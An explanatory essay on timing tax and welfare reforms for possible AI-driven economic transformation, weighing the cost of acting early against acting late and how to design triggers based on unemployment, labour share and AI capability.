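Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect bigger versions of today's systems, helped by AI-run research, to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI also needs new ideas, and their forecasts range from the 2030s to beyond 2050. "Economic skeptics" may agree with either camp about the technology, but they expect factories, regulators and businesses to adapt slowly, so they forecast the economic transformation for the 2040s or later.

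Sarma and colleagues warn that a policy designed for the first camp's dates may come too early if the second camp is right, and that a society that waits for certainty may be unprepared if the first camp is right. They wrote in April 2026, before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn. Those results count against the more doubtful members of the second camp, but they hardly affect the economic skeptics, who never disputed that AI could become very capable. The economic skeptics' objection is the most important one for tax and welfare reform.

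Some reforms make sense whichever camp is right.

| Reform | If AI transforms the economy soon | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Faster unemployment payments | Essential | Useful in the next recession |
| Better data on jobs and pay | Gives earlier warning | Useful for ordinary policy |
| Public wealth fund | Pays out a share of large profits | An ordinary investment that may lose money |
| Tax on computing | Raises money that wages no longer provide | Discourages useful investment |
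| Basic income that people can live on | Replaces lost pay | Needs high taxes and reduces work |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | Buy a little time | Keep weak firms going |

The reforms in the first two rows are worth starting immediately. Many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that would be worth fixing even without AI. These systems struggled with the number of claims during the pandemic. According to Anthropic, those states took months to introduce emergency benefits and paid out billions of dollars wrongly.

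A wealth fund is useful mainly if AI transforms the economy, but starting one early does limited harm because the government can sell the shares. The reforms in the last three rows, however, would each do damage every year until the transformation came. Some help for workers could also become harmful later. Anthropic warns that policies designed for a temporary slump may tie income more closely to having a job, when a permanent loss of jobs would require loosening that tie.

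### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

Suppose one forecast puts the transformation in 2032 and another in 2052, and a reform takes five years to set up. A government that starts in 2027 will be ready for the earlier date, but if the later forecast is right, it will run the reform for twenty years before anyone needs it. A government that plans to start in 2047 will be five years late if the earlier forecast is right, because it will notice the transformation in 2032, start then and finish in 2037.

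Let E be the cost of running the reform for a year when nobody needs it, L the cost of a year without it when people do, and p the chance that the early forecast is right. Acting now has an expected cost of 20(1 − p)E, and waiting has an expected cost of 5pL. Acting now is therefore cheaper if

L/E > 4(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of the early date | Acting now is cheaper if a late year costs more than |
|---|---|
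| 10% | 36 early years |
| 20% | 16 early years |
| 50% | 4 early years |
| 80% | 1 early year |

The same forecast can justify one reform and rule out another. Suppose a modern payment system costs $2 billion a year to maintain, and lacking one in a crisis costs households $100 billion a year. Being a year late then costs as much as being fifty years early, so the government should build the system even if transformative AI has only a 10% chance of arriving by the early date. Now suppose a basic income would lower output by $500 billion in a year when nobody needed it, and going without it would cost $1 trillion in a year when people did. Being a year late then costs only twice as much as being a year early, so the government should introduce the basic income now only if the chance of AI arriving by the early date is more than one-third.

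The result also depends on the delay ending after five years. If Drago and Laine are right that workers will lose their political power, a government that waits may never act. Going without the basic income for twenty years instead of five would cut the required probability from two-thirds to one-third. People who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about starting now if they differ on whether voters will keep their influence.

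A government can avoid much of this problem by separating preparation from payment. Suppose passing laws, collecting records and writing software take four of the five years, and starting the payments takes only the last. With even odds on the two dates and the same costs for a basic income, the expected cost is $5 trillion for starting in full now and $2.5 trillion for doing nothing until the transformation comes. Preparing now and paying later leaves people without support for at most one year, so its expected cost is about $0.5 trillion, plus a little to keep the system ready. The government then needs a way to decide when to start paying.

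### When a trigger works

A trigger starts a policy when a measurement reaches a set level, whatever the year. The law must specify what to measure, what level counts, how long the measurement must stay there and what happens when it falls back. Otherwise, politicians have to argue about these details during a crisis. OpenAI's plan would expand support once measures of displacement pass "pre-defined thresholds", but *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous critique, objects that the plan doesn't define them.

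The United States already has such a trigger. Since 1970 its Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic points out that the triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. It suggests one automatic rule for every state.

A trigger works in time only if the gap between the signal and the harm is longer than the reform's lead time plus the delay in publishing the figures. Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and rises by three percentage points a year, reaching 10% after two years. If the 10% figure triggers a reform with a lead time of five years, unemployment will be 25% when the reform begins to work. To have the reform ready at 10%, the government would have to begin three years before unemployment started to rise, when the figures would not yet show an increase.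 It could still use a trigger for a payment that takes only a month to arrive.

Unemployment might also be the wrong thing to measure, since it never rises in Korinek and Suh's model, even when pay collapses. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labor force participation and workers' share of national income. In the model's fastest scenario, that share falls by about 16 percentage points a year, so a five-point fall would set off a trigger in about four months. If publishing and checking the figures took another six months, the government would have a little over two years left before pay collapsed.

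The same trigger could also go off needlessly. In the economists' ordinary forecast, workers' share of income falls gradually by five percentage points by the late 2040s, without any collapse in pay. A better trigger would be a rapid fall, such as three points within two years. Even then, a government would want to check whether the cause was a recession or a change in how the share is measured.

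Output is an even less reliable signal. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that AI was "massively deflationary" and that "GDP may go down" while people's quality of life rose a great deal. If he is right, a trigger based on a jump in GDP could miss the transformation entirely. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman also said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", yet could make no confident prediction about 2029. He found it hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people would be able to do, or how quickly. Such uncertainty about the world three years later is a good reason to avoid committing to a detailed reform by a fixed date, but it also makes it harder to choose what a trigger should measure.

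Measures of AI ability would give more warning. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or has largely automated more than half of AI research. But they advise against letting such thresholds trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none changed policy much on its own. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. These doubts apply less to economic measures, since an unemployed person needs money whatever caused the job loss.

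Governments could use both kinds of signal for different steps. Progress in AI could prompt them to draft laws and complete payment records, which cost little if the alarm is false. Falling pay or employment could then start the payments. This fits the advice of Sarma and colleagues, who think economic policy can respond to observable effects if governments build the means to respond years earlier. They doubt that retraining and job creation could keep up if AI replaces a wide range of office work very quickly.

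Slowing the change would also make triggers more useful. If unemployment rose by one percentage point a year instead of three, a reform that began at 10% and took five years to prepare would be ready at 15% instead of 25%. Altman now wants limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, mainly so that people can stay in control. Anthropic would support rules to slow job losses once unemployment reached about 10%, as long as they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

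A trigger would start Anthropic's investment accounts too late, because the money needs years to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 invested in 2027 would be worth about $1,400 in 2032 and $5,400 in 2052. Anthropic says the accounts have to begin before any disruption is visible, and admits that they could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon. Starting the accounts early would therefore help people most if the transformation came late.
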